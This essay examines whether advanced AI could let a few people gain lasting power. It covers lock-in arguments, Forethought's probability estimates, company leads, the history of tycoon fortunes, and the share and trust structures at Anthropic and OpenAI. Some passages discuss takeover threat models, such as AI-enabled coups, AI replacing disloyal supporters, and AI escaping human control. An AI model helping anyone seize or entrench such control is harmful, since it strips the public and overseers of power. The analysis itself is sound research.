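This route needs neither hyperbolic growth nor a lead over rivals. It could happen in every country at once, with 3 percent growth and dozens of competing AI companies, so it doesn't necessarily put anyone in control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole could lose influence, including the owners and politicians who have to keep delegating to AI to compete. Their argument supports the claim that power will shift away from workers, but it gives little indication of who would gain that power or whether they could keep it.

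### Why control might last

Past regimes have tended to fall when rulers died and their successors wanted other things, supporters changed sides, subjects revolted, foreign armies invaded, or economic change made new people powerful. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to avoid such endings. They think AI-based institutions could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue it competently for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

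The argument relies on software being able to outlast people. A founder's instructions normally lose influence as the people who understood them die. A computer can store the same data indefinitely by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the rest. If those data include AI systems that understand the founder's goals, later officials can consult the original systems instead of guessing what the founder would have wanted. If the copies are kept in many places, some would survive a fire, earthquake or war that destroyed others.

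Loyal AI would also protect a ruler from disloyal supporters and rebellious subjects. Davidson and colleagues point out that a new ruler could use AI to replace even the people who had backed the coup, and that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing if AI did the work. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that those in power would probably use their advantage in AI to secure their power further, making its concentration self-reinforcing.

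Foreign rivals are harder to remove than domestic ones. A regime with perfect control at home could still lose a war or fall behind economically. To make its position permanent, it would have to dominate the world or reach a settlement with the other powers and have AI systems enforce it. A large lead matters most here, because it might allow one actor to eliminate its rivals before they caught up. If AI is also the last major transition, no later technology would create new rivals.

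Lasting control does not require fixed values, since a dictator with a permanent hold on power could still change his mind or decide to share power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "value lock-in" for the separate danger that AI freezes present moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. Permanent control and frozen values are both forms of lock-in, but values could be frozen even under a government that most people supported at the time.

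Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lasting control would be possible, but they don't establish that anyone would achieve it or want to. The AI systems would have to keep the founder's goals through every improvement and apply them to situations the founder never imagined, which would require a much better solution to the control problem than anyone has now. If twenty people took power together, they would also have to agree on what to preserve. Still, the argument gives a reason why the people in charge when technological change ends might stay in charge, which the simple claim that AI is the last transition does not provide.

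### Forethought's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This is one person's estimate, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

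Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both conditions hold would get an overall probability of about 11 or 12 percent from this source, and would have to consider separately what happens if AI escapes human control. If both conditions hold, the remaining 77 percent would also include bad outcomes, such as a world ruled by a party elite of several hundred people.

Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for more than half of the total. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a political partner account for only about 8 percent, mainly because their own government could notice their growing power and step in.

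The numbers combine nonplus's overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and a reader could reasonably arrive at 5 percent or 50. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the total because it follows from an argument that others can check. A government already has an army, a police force and the legal right to use them, so it has fewer steps to complete than a company does.

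That argument assumes the government would notice in time and want to act. It is much weaker if the government is the company's partner, which is one of the two routes that nonplus considers most likely. And a government strong enough to stop any company might be the danger. When CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand Anthropic's technology to the government, he replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, according to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies. He has an interest in keeping his company independent, but the estimates in Forethought's newsletter give his answer some support.

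### How close rivals are now

No company has a long lead now. In June 2026, Cotra put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though Astra was three points behind on another.

People in the industry seem to expect this to continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, asked an audience of about a hundred people, about 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was three months, and the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop AI more safely. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence,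 but these people know more than most about how far apart the companies are.

Theft could make a lead shorter still. Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that security at the leading laboratories is too weak. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there was a good chance the system, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen. Christiano considers this a danger because it makes slowing down riskier. But weak security also makes permanent control by a single company less likely, although the thief might be an autocracy.

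Open models, which anyone can download and run, keep the technology from belonging to a few companies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

### Whether a four-month lag protects anyone

A four-month lag creates a small gap at today's pace, but on a hyperbolic path the size of the gap depends on how far along the leader is. These figures use the same formula as before, with b equal to 1.

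| Time the leader has left | Leader's size compared with a rival one year behind | Leader's size compared with a rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.02 times | 1.007 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| A tenth of a year | 11 times | 4.3 times |
| 1 week | 53 times | 18 times |

A shorter lag delays when the leader pulls away but doesn't prevent it. The protection it gives depends on where the hyperbolic phase ends. If growth levelled off once output was doubling every year, a rival four months behind would end up about 20 percent smaller than the leader. If it levelled off with output doubling every three months, the leader would stay about 2.5 times as large as the rival. The enormous gaps in the table's bottom rows would appear only if the phase continued almost to the end of the curve, and they would last only a few months.

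Such speeds seem a long way off for the economy as a whole, because they would require machines that build more machines extremely fast. They are more plausible for AI software. If returns to research are well above 1, a company's lead in AI research could become very large before its share of the economy changed much. If returns are about 1, which is the central estimate, a four-month lag stays about as important as it is now.

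The lag might also change. Epoch AI's comparison covers only released models. If a company used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, open models would be seven months behind. With a tenth of a year left, the leader would then be almost seven times as large as a rival using open models. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have good reason to release nothing. Its rivals could then no longer learn from its products, and the makers of open models might stop publishing theirs.

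Access to a model also does not give everyone an equal share of AI labour. Anyone can download an open model, but running a million copies takes data centres that few organisations own. Open models therefore protect other companies and governments more than they protect individuals, who would depend on one of those organisations to defend them.

Four months would be enough to find and fix many of the flaws that a new model could exploit, if the leader let defenders use the model first. A legislature would have very little time to notice that a company had become too powerful, agree on a response and enforce it. A leader who wanted lasting control would also be short of time, because it would have only those four months to turn better software into physical power over people who still had armies.

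## Who grew rich from earlier technologies

The argument from precedent combines the claim that technology wealth has always gone to a few founders with the claim that those founders were alike. These claims are separate, since wealth could go to a handful of people with little in common, or to thousands of people from the same kind of family.

### The Economist's ranking of tycoons

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026) compares the leaders of today's AI companies with past tycoons. It covers 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet. For each wave, the journalists picked the five people most responsible for controlling, distributing and popularising the technology. They scored each person on wealth, on the revenue, workforce and market value of their companies at their peak, and on how firmly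 they controlled those companies. To compare different periods, they measured the figures against the economy or population of the time. The scores for control were subjective, and the early figures are rough because many tycoons disguised their fortunes.

Henry Ford ranks first. He was less rich than John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, whose fortune equaled about 1.5 percent of American GDP, or more than $400 billion in today's economy. But Ford employed far more people, about 0.15 percent of the population in 1925, and his family owned the entire company after he bought out the other shareholders in 1919. In 1917, more than two in five cars on American roads were Model Ts. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranks fourth, and Elon Musk ranks eighth, mainly because of his cars and rockets.

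Picking five people for each technology will always produce a short list of powerful people. If ten thousand people had shared the car industry's profits equally, the same method would still have produced five car tycoons, though with much lower scores. The ranking therefore gives a good idea of how powerful the leading figures became, but not of how much of the reward went to everyone else.

The Economist also concludes that tycoons are necessary for innovation. It cites research that credits the Model T with making Americans the first people to adopt cars widely. This is good evidence that Ford mattered. But testing whether tycoons are necessary requires looking for technologies that spread without one, and The Economist could not find any by starting with a list of five tycoons.

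In a longer list of rich people, however, trade, real estate and finance together produced more millionaires than manufacturing did. *Great Fortunes of the Gilded Age* (Rockoff, 2008) analyses 4,050 American millionaires whom the New York Tribune listed in 1892, about one household in 3,300. About a quarter had made their money in manufacturing, 12 percent in wholesale trade, and about 9 percent each in finance and real estate. About a fifth had inherited it.

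Many of these people owed their money to new technology indirectly. In Chicago, meatpackers moved carcasses continuously past workers who each made one cut, and 19 of the city's 280 millionaires came from that business. The factories drew workers to the city, and the workers needed houses and shops. The price of land in the central business district rose from $1,000 per foot of street frontage in 1877 to $4,000 about fifteen years later, which enriched people who had bought it early and invented nothing.

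Wealth became more concentrated in the late nineteenth century. In Massachusetts, which has the best records, the richest 1 percent of male households held 27 percent of taxable wealth in 1870 and 37 percent in 1900. But founders of technology companies were a minority of the rich, even though the period is famous for them.

### What innovators keep of the value they create

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations since the Second World War. Nearly all the rest went to other people, mostly customers, who paid less or got something better.

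NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that the estimate has two parts. Innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the benefit, and their share then shrinks as rivals copy or improve on their work. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society and its inventor earns $7 in the first year. If competition cuts those earnings by a fifth each year, the inventor gets $5.60 in the second year and $4.48 in the third. After fifteen years the inventor has earned about $34, a little over 2 percent of the $1,500 society has gained.

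Innovators can make enormous fortunes even if, on average, they keep only 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. At that rate, the innovators behind something worth $10 trillion to the world would receive $220 billion, and a founder who owned a fifth of that would have $44 billion. Nordhaus measured the share innovators receive collectively, whereas a ranking of tycoons depends on how unequally they divide it. His figure is also an average over a whole economy, so some innovators must have kept much more than 2.2 percent and others nothing.

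According to ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), only 13.8 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States, so each success has to pay for about seven attempts. The think tank uses this figure to defend high profits. The figure is also a reason not to judge the rewards of innovation by its winners, because a list of tycoons leaves out the investors whose money went into the failures.

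Investors have badly overestimated before how much of the gains from innovation companies would keep. Nordhaus calculated that if "new economy" companies had kept 90 percent of the gains from their innovations, about forty times the usual share, their market value would have risen by about $6 trillion. It actually rose by close to that amount between 1995 and 2000, so the companies would have had to keep about that share to justify their stock prices. Prices began to collapse in 2000.

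If innovators capture only a small share of the value they create, that is more reassuring about prices than about power. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year. If AI one day doubled it, 2.2 percent of the extra output would be over $2 trillion a year. Whoever received that money could buy a great deal of influence, even with 98 percent of the benefit going to everyone else.

### Railways and the owners of scarce positions

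Technologies differ widely around Nordhaus's average. One explanation is that the money goes to whoever owns something that everyone else needs and cannot easily replace. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue that technological revolutions hardly ever create lasting wealth where they begin. They note that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the great railway fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive.

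Railways fit this explanation well. A company that built good locomotives had to compete with other builders, but the owner of the only line between two cities had no rival, because a second line would have been very expensive to build and would have split the traffic. Rockoff cites a study by the economist Brad DeLong of the largest American fortunes of the time, those worth at least 20,000 times annual national output per person. Most of their owners had built or financed railways.

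*China is using the steel playbook on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) similarly attributes the steel fortunes to ownership of "choke points" such as mines, mills and railways. Land is the purest example of a choke point, because nobody can make more of it. Of the 473 real estate millionaires on the 1892 list, 455 were still on a similar list ten years later, despite a banking panic and two recessions. Rockoff had expected manufacturers to be more likely than property speculators to stay rich, but found the reverse.

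Manidis and Roberts call such positions "commanding heights", after a phrase of Lenin's, and define them as scarce positions whose holders durably capture the gains. This makes part of their argument true by definition, because a position that stopped being profitable for its owner would not count as a commanding height. Investors need to know in advance which positions will last, which is much harder than defining them. Manidis and Roberts give the example of Warren Buffett, who was still buying newspapers in 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half of what he had paid. Local newspapers had been a scarce position for as long as advertisers had no alternative.

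The contrast between inventors and owners can also be overstated. The historian Chester Destler studied 43 of the most famous "robber barons", as critics called the era's tycoons, and classed only three as genuinely innovative. Yet he found that 38 had contributed something new, if only in advertising or finance, and he credited Cornelius Vanderbilt with improving how railways worked. Rockoff seems about right in concluding that the robber baron was seldom the first to invent or apply a technology, but was the first to use it to gain a decisive cost advantage.

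### Containers, which enriched almost nobody in shipping

The shipping container changed the world economy, but the people who introduced it made very little money from it. A typical ocean-going ship in the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, and dockworkers handled each one several times. Shipping goods by sea often cost 15 or 20 percent of their value. *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017) describes how Malcom McLean, the owner of a trucking company in North Carolina, decided to lift truck bodies straight onto a ship. His first voyage, in April 1956, carried 58 of them from Newark to Houston. Sixty years later, about 10 million containers a year were arriving at American ports.

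McLean held patents on his containers, but he could not use them to keep others out without losing much of the containers' benefit. Containers save money only if any crane can lift any box, but every shipping line had designed its own fittings. After a decade of failed talks about a common standard, McLean let the whole industry use his patents royalty-free. The resulting standard made container shipping a worldwide business, and it let any company able to buy ships compete with his.

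The venture capitalist Jerry Neumann uses the history of container shipping as a warning to investors in AI. Code Mala Tang summarises his account in *Why Investing in AI Mirrors the Container Shipping Boom*. Large shipping companies bought so many vessels that by 1968 there was more capacity than cargo, and they cut prices to fill it. Malcom McLean, who pioneered container shipping, sold his company to the tobacco firm R.J. Reynolds in 1969. When he returned to shipping in 1978, he ordered a dozen very large ships designed to save fuel, just before the price of oil collapsed. His new company went bankrupt in 1986.

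Neumann concludes, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *AI Will Not Make You Rich*, that containers made "only a single founder temporarily rich" and one investor a little richer. This is a slight exaggeration, as Tang's summary also mentions shipbuilders, port contractors and later giants such as Maersk and Evergreen. But owning the biggest ships did not guarantee a profit. *The Megaships That Broke Global Trade* (Levinson, 2020) describes how firms and governments lost their bets on a new generation of giant vessels.

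The largest gains went to customers. Cheap shipping helped IKEA sell furniture around the world and helped Walmart keep its shelves full without large stocks. Walmart's founding family became one of the richest in the world, so the container arguably contributed to a great fortune, though in an industry McLean never entered. Neumann expects AI to follow the same course. He thinks that, apart from a few lucky early investors, the people who make money will be those who get out early, as McLean did the first time (Meriwether-Hocker, 2025, *Jerry Neumann*).

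### Computers and software

Neumann contrasts containers with computing, which he says made thousands of founders, employees and investors rich because it came as a surprise. Intel invented the microprocessor in 1971 as a simpler way to make calculators. By 1975 a rival company was selling one for $25, and hobbyists could build computers without anyone's permission. Large manufacturers such as IBM saw no market for these machines and ignored them for years, which gave the hobbyists' companies time to grow. Apple raised about $100 million when it went public in 1980.

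Shipping companies did not need such luck to notice the container. They understood transport and had the money to copy McLean's idea once he had shown that it worked.

Software has other advantages for a founder. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so a successful company can serve millions of customers without its founders having to sell most of their shares to pay for factories. Customers also become reluctant to leave once their files and habits depend on a program. Microsoft's founders began by writing software and ended up owning the operating system on most of the world's personal computers, which gave them a scarce market position as well as an invention.

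Even here the rewards were less concentrated than a list of five names suggests, because software companies often paid employees partly in shares. Whether AI will be more like software or more like containers is an open question. Neumann agrees with Perez that AI is a late stage of the computing revolution, and thinks competition will eliminate most of the profits of companies building AI models. Manidis and Roberts also expect models to become cheap, but think the owners of whatever AI depends on will prosper. Both views contradict the prediction that AI's founders must grow rich because founders always have. These writers were all addressing investors, and it is too early to tell whether either view is right.

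### Family origin

Andrew Carnegie, a weaver's son from Scotland who arrived in America poor and became its leading steelmaker, was unusual among industrialists. Gregory and Neu found that only 10 percent of the heads and senior managers of large textile, steel and railway companies in the 1870s were immigrants, and that most came from upper-class or upper-middle-class families. In *Rags to Riches Revisited*, Ingham found that the vast majority of 696 iron and steel manufacturers were sons of fairly wealthy merchants, manufacturers or bankers.

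Rogers (2004), in *The Social Background of Nineteenth-Century Innovators in the American Iron and Steel*, compared these findings with findings on 70 people whom later historians identified as having changed the steel industry and 50 magnates who developed mining in the American West. The percentages below are for fathers' occupations, except in the first row, which gives the occupations of married men in 1880 as a rough guide to the population.

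| Group | Businessmen | Professionals | Farmers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married working men, 1880 | 10 | 3 | 41 | 46 |
| Steel executives of the 1870s | 47 | 16 | 26 | 11 |
| Steel executives, 1874–1900 | 72 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Steel innovators | 50 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| Western mining magnates | 41 | 15 | 39 | 5 |

Businessmen's sons were heavily over-represented in every group. Among steel executives in the last quarter of the century, they were about seven times as common as businessmen were in the population. But people who changed an industry came from a wider range of families than people who only ran one. About a third of the steel innovators were the sons of farmers or workers, twice the proportion among the later executives. Immigrants made up 24 percent of the innovators and 12 percent of the executives.

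Rogers found that immigrants made up 28 percent of the innovators who had built or organised companies, but only 15 percent of the technical experts. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the immigrants had brought European technical knowledge with them. He suggests that a treasurer or senior manager needs the schooling and connections that wealthy families provide, while someone who transforms an industry needs originality and a willingness to take risks, which are less tied to class.

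The evidence for this is thin because the groups are small and historians chose the innovators with hindsight. The innovators' fathers also differed little from those of the 1870s executives, which Rogers attributes to the 1870s being an unusually inventive decade for steel. If he is right, a new industry such as AI should have more outsiders at the top than an old one, but still far more children of the well-off than chance would produce.

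### Education and sex

The people who grew rich from earlier technologies varied widely in their formal education. Carnegie went to work in a cotton mill at thirteen, and McLean stocked shelves in a grocery store soon after finishing high school. Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg didn't finish university either, but both had studied at Harvard. A founder in a technical field now usually needs access to advanced training, though not necessarily a degree.

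The most consistent trait is sex. Every tycoon The Economist names is a man. Temin's *The Stability of the American Business Elite* (1999) found much the same among the people who ran American companies, who had remained white, male and mostly native-born Protestants for a century. He argued that discrimination at work could not explain this. He thought it more likely that these men made the best managers because they had received the best education, as a result of past discrimination against everyone else.

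This explanation covers who manages large companies, but founders don't have to be hired by anyone. Its prediction also looks doubtful for women, who have earned more than half of American bachelor's degrees since the early 1980s, yet the founders of the largest technology companies are still nearly all men. Access to university can't be the whole cause, though access to particular subjects, employers and investors may be. Nineteenth-century women faced more direct barriers. In many American states, until the law changed, a married woman could not own property or sign a contract in her own name, which made founding a steel company nearly impossible.

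### Age

The popular image of a technology founder as a man of about twenty comes from computing. Gates co-founded Microsoft at 19, Zuckerberg launched Facebook at 19, and Steve Jobs co-founded Apple at 21, though Bezos was 30 when he started Amazon. Ford was 39 when he founded the Ford Motor Company. McLean was in his early forties and had spent more than twenty years in trucking when his first container ship sailed. Vanderbilt made his first fortune from steamboats and was in his late sixties when he began buying control of New York's railways.

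These are only famous cases, so they are weak evidence about the age at which founders in general succeed, but they are enough to refute the idea that successful founders have always been young. The age differences also make sense, because a teenager could write a program on a cheap computer, but reorganising a country's freight required a company, money and a detailed knowledge of how freight moved.

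### Access to capital

The amount of money a founder needs depends on the technology and on how early they start. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Creation of the Modern American Economy* puts the average investment in an American factory in 1880 at less than $1,800. Standard Oil was worth $600 million at its height, more than 300,000 times as much. Someone with modest savings could open a workshop, but could not have challenged Rockefeller once Standard Oil had grown that large.

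McLean's career shows both stages. He started in 1934 with one used truck, which he drove himself while still selling petrol. In 1955, according to the Richmond Fed, he sold a company with 1,776 trucks for $6 million and spent the money on a shipping line. He was poor when he founded his first business but rich by the time he introduced the container. Researchers would class him as self-made if they looked only at his childhood, but as someone who already had capital if they looked only at his bank balance in 1955.

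### From early advantage to ownership

Several of these traits are connected because an advantage at one stage of life makes the next stage easier. A child whose parents own a business learns early that starting one is normal, and meets customers, lenders and engineers. Somebody who grows up near a new technology may get to try it before most people have heard of it.

That exposure makes it easier to get money. A founder with family savings can work without a salary for a year or two, and one with the right connections can find investors who already trust them. A founder with neither may have a better idea but never get far enough to prove it.

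Money then affects how much of the company the founder keeps. Suppose a founder raises money four times and gives investors 20 percent of the company each time. The founder ends up with 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Another founder who is desperate for cash and has to give up 30 percent each time ends up with 24 percent. If both companies become worth $10 billion, the first founder has $4.1 billion and the second has $2.4 billion. The first may still be able to outvote the other shareholders, but the second probably can't.

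Small advantages at each stage multiply. If someone from a wealthy family were twice as likely to encounter a technology early, twice as likely to get funding afterwards, and twice as likely to keep the business going until it succeeded, they would be eight times as likely to become a rich founder. No single stage would look especially unfair. The imbalance among the steel executives is roughly eightfold, though the calculation doesn't prove that it arose this way.

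This account also suggests that the result would be different for a technology that needs billions of dollars before its first sale. Cheap microprocessors let people start computer companies they could never have afforded a decade earlier, but such a technology would favour people who already have wealthy backers, wherever they grew up.

### Whether it has "always" been so

New technologies have not always brought their founders lasting wealth. The shipping container enriched its founder only for a time, and Gutenberg is another exception. Founders have also differed in age and schooling, though their family origins have been broadly similar and nearly all have been men.

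Nearly all of this evidence is also American. The Economist chose American waves of technology, the lists of millionaires and executives come from American newspapers and companies, and Nordhaus measured American business. The United States has had unusually large private companies and, for much of its history, unusually low taxes on the rich. In many European countries, the state built the railways or took them over. The Soviet Union built power stations, steelworks and spacecraft without creating private fortunes from them.

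Soviet industry had no tycoons because the party leadership controlled it, and power there was far more concentrated than in Rockefeller's America. Who grows rich from a technology depends heavily on law and politics, and a country can prevent private fortunes without spreading power more widely.

A weaker version of the argument from precedent is well supported. In America, new technologies have often made a small number of people extremely rich, most of them men from comfortable families. This pattern is a reasonable starting point for a forecast about AI, but it is drawn from a few dozen cases in one country and gives no reason to think it would hold under different laws.

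### How law, tax and competition cut the tycoons down

American law changed, largely because of the tycoons. In 1907 the banker John Pierpont Morgan organised the rescue of the financial system, and six years later Congress created the Federal Reserve, partly so that the country would never again depend on one man for such a rescue. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that Standard Oil had violated antitrust law and ordered it split into 34 companies. Reforms in the 1930s made it harder for one person to control a large group of companies through a holding company.

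Breaking up a company doesn't necessarily make its owners poorer. Standard Oil's shareholders, including Rockefeller, received shares in the companies that replaced it. But they could no longer run most of the American oil industry as a single company, which matters more for the question of control. The threat of a break-up has sometimes been enough to restrain a company. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, and although an appeals court overturned the order, the experience chastened the company, in The Economist's view.

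Taxes work more slowly, by reducing how fast a fortune grows. The United States had no federal income tax for most of the Gilded Age. The Civil War income tax lapsed in 1872, the Supreme Court struck down another in 1895, and a permanent one came only after a constitutional amendment in 1913. Rockoff estimates that shares returned about 9 percent a year after inflation during the period. A dollar invested at that rate for thirty years becomes about $13, or just over $6 if each year's return is taxed at 30 percent.

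The richest 1 percent of Americans owned about 38 percent of the country's wealth in 1916. Their share fell sharply during the Depression and the Second World War and stayed lower for the rest of the century. Taxes surely helped to keep it down, but the timing suggests that economic collapse and war caused much of the initial decline.

New competitors have been the most common threat. General Motors overtook Ford in the late 1920s by offering a choice of models when Ford was still selling one. Chinese companies, with state support and enormous scale, later undercut American steelmakers. Carnegie had sold his company to Morgan in 1901, so the competition hurt its later owners, not his fortune. Other tycoons spread their risks while they were still in business, so their fortunes could survive if a rival destroyed the company. Of the millionaires on the 1892 list with a recorded second source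 of wealth, just over half had found it in finance or real estate.

All of these remedies took time. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the Supreme Court broke it up 41 years later. The federal case against the company took more than four of those years. If AI let a company grow ten times as fast, it would reach the same position in about four years, roughly as long as the case took.

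## Who owns and controls the leading AI companies

After 1919, Henry Ford's family owned all of his company and held all the votes. The founders of today's leading AI companies own much smaller shares because they have sold stock to pay for computers and staff. Several still hold more than half the votes, through legal arrangements that separate voting power from the right to a company's profits.

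### How a small owner can control a company

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors choose its chief executive. If every share carries one vote, a founder who owns a tenth of the company can lose any election. The usual remedy is to give the founder's shares extra votes. With ten votes a share, the same founder has

(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53 percent

of the votes. These shares typically become ordinary ones when the founder sells them, so a founder who sold half would drop to about a third of the votes.

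*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, though perhaps only because the founders of promising companies can insist on keeping control.

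A company can also give a single share a fixed percentage of the votes, so its holders keep that percentage however much other stock they sell. Or it can let an outside body, such as a trust or a non-profit parent, appoint directors. That body can then control the company without any claim on its profits.

The table shows who has the most formal power at five companies. The figures for Meta and for Alphabet, Google's parent, date from 2025. Those for SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, are from before SpaceX went public in 2026.

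| Company | Who holds control | Economic stake | Control rights | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 9 percent together | 50.1 percent of general votes through a founders' company | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26 percent | Appoints and can remove the directors | October 2025 |
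| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13 percent | About 61 percent of votes | 2025 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 12 percent together | About 52 percent of votes | 2025 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 42 percent | About 79 percent of votes | Before the 2026 listing |

The people who run a company don't always control it. Page and Brin gave up their management jobs at Alphabet in 2019 but could still outvote all the other shareholders. OpenAI's chief executive has no such voting power to protect his position.

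### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has since raised a great deal of money, so these percentages have probably fallen. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the restructuring.

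An earlier OpenAI board's right to appoint and dismiss people proved limited in practice. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

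The directors had acted within their legal powers, but the company could not have carried on without its staff and Microsoft's computers. Whoever has the legal right to decide also needs the people who do the work to accept the decision. A board that explained itself better might have won, and one case doesn't show that such boards always lose.

### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts shares promised but not yet issued. The share count supports this estimate. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, which it described as 5 percent of the total, into a charitable fund. That implies about 16.9 billion shares before the listing. Adding 980 million gives at most 17.9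 billion, worth $1.49 trillion at the listing price. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, puts the company's value at only about $1.1 trillion two days after the listing, at $85 a share. That figure probably leaves out the shares not yet issued.

The reported fortune of about $20 billion for each founder is also right, at least on paper. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing and kept between 237 and 241 million, including some stock options. At $83 a share, each founder's holding is worth $19.7 to $20 billion. Together, the founders own a little over 9 percent of the company, or about 1.3 percent each.

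The sources disagree about Sam McCandlish's stake. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* lists him with about 232 million shares before the listing, while Financial Express lists 243 million. The difference is worth almost $1 billion but barely affects the total. An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has been at Anthropic from the start and often appears in lists of its founders, but he has no part in the founders' company and the prospectus doesn't disclose his stake.

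Anthropic's founders hold small stakes for founders. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) puts Dario Amodei's stake at roughly 2 percent and counts it among the smallest that any founder and chief executive has held when a company went public. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, and the founders' share of the company shrank as investors took more of it.

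### How four people can decide the vote

Anthropic's founders have far more votes than their stakes would give them. The company has five classes of share:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote a share.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company called Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders, holds it.
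- Class T is a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board.
- Class N carries the same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes. Amazon and Google hold shares of this kind.
- Class E gives employees votes on a few special matters.

Class E, Class F and Class T shares give no claim on profits. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting the founders' 50.1 percent.

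Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders also vote their own Class A stock, which gives each of them another 1.6 percent of the votes. If all seven agreed, they would cast about 61 percent.

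A founder remains in Founder LLC by keeping at least 2 percent of the Class A shares they held at the listing. If all seven founders sold or gave away the other 98 percent, any four of them could still outvote everyone else while together owning about 19 million shares, roughly a tenth of one percent of the company. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could outvote everyone else. The arrangement ends only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

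The 50.1 percent covers mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. This gives the founders a veto over any sale of the company and protects them from a revolt by investors. It doesn't give them a majority of the board, which can dismiss a chief executive.

### Who chooses the trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. The board picked the first trustees in 2023, and Anthropic has said that existing trustees elect future ones. Trustees serve one-year terms. Neither shareholders nor founders vote on who becomes a trustee.

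The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. They have impressive records, but none made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not for overseeing AI safety.

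The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than most directors. But the fifth seat is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hoped for a similar job would have a reason not to antagonise the company's leaders.

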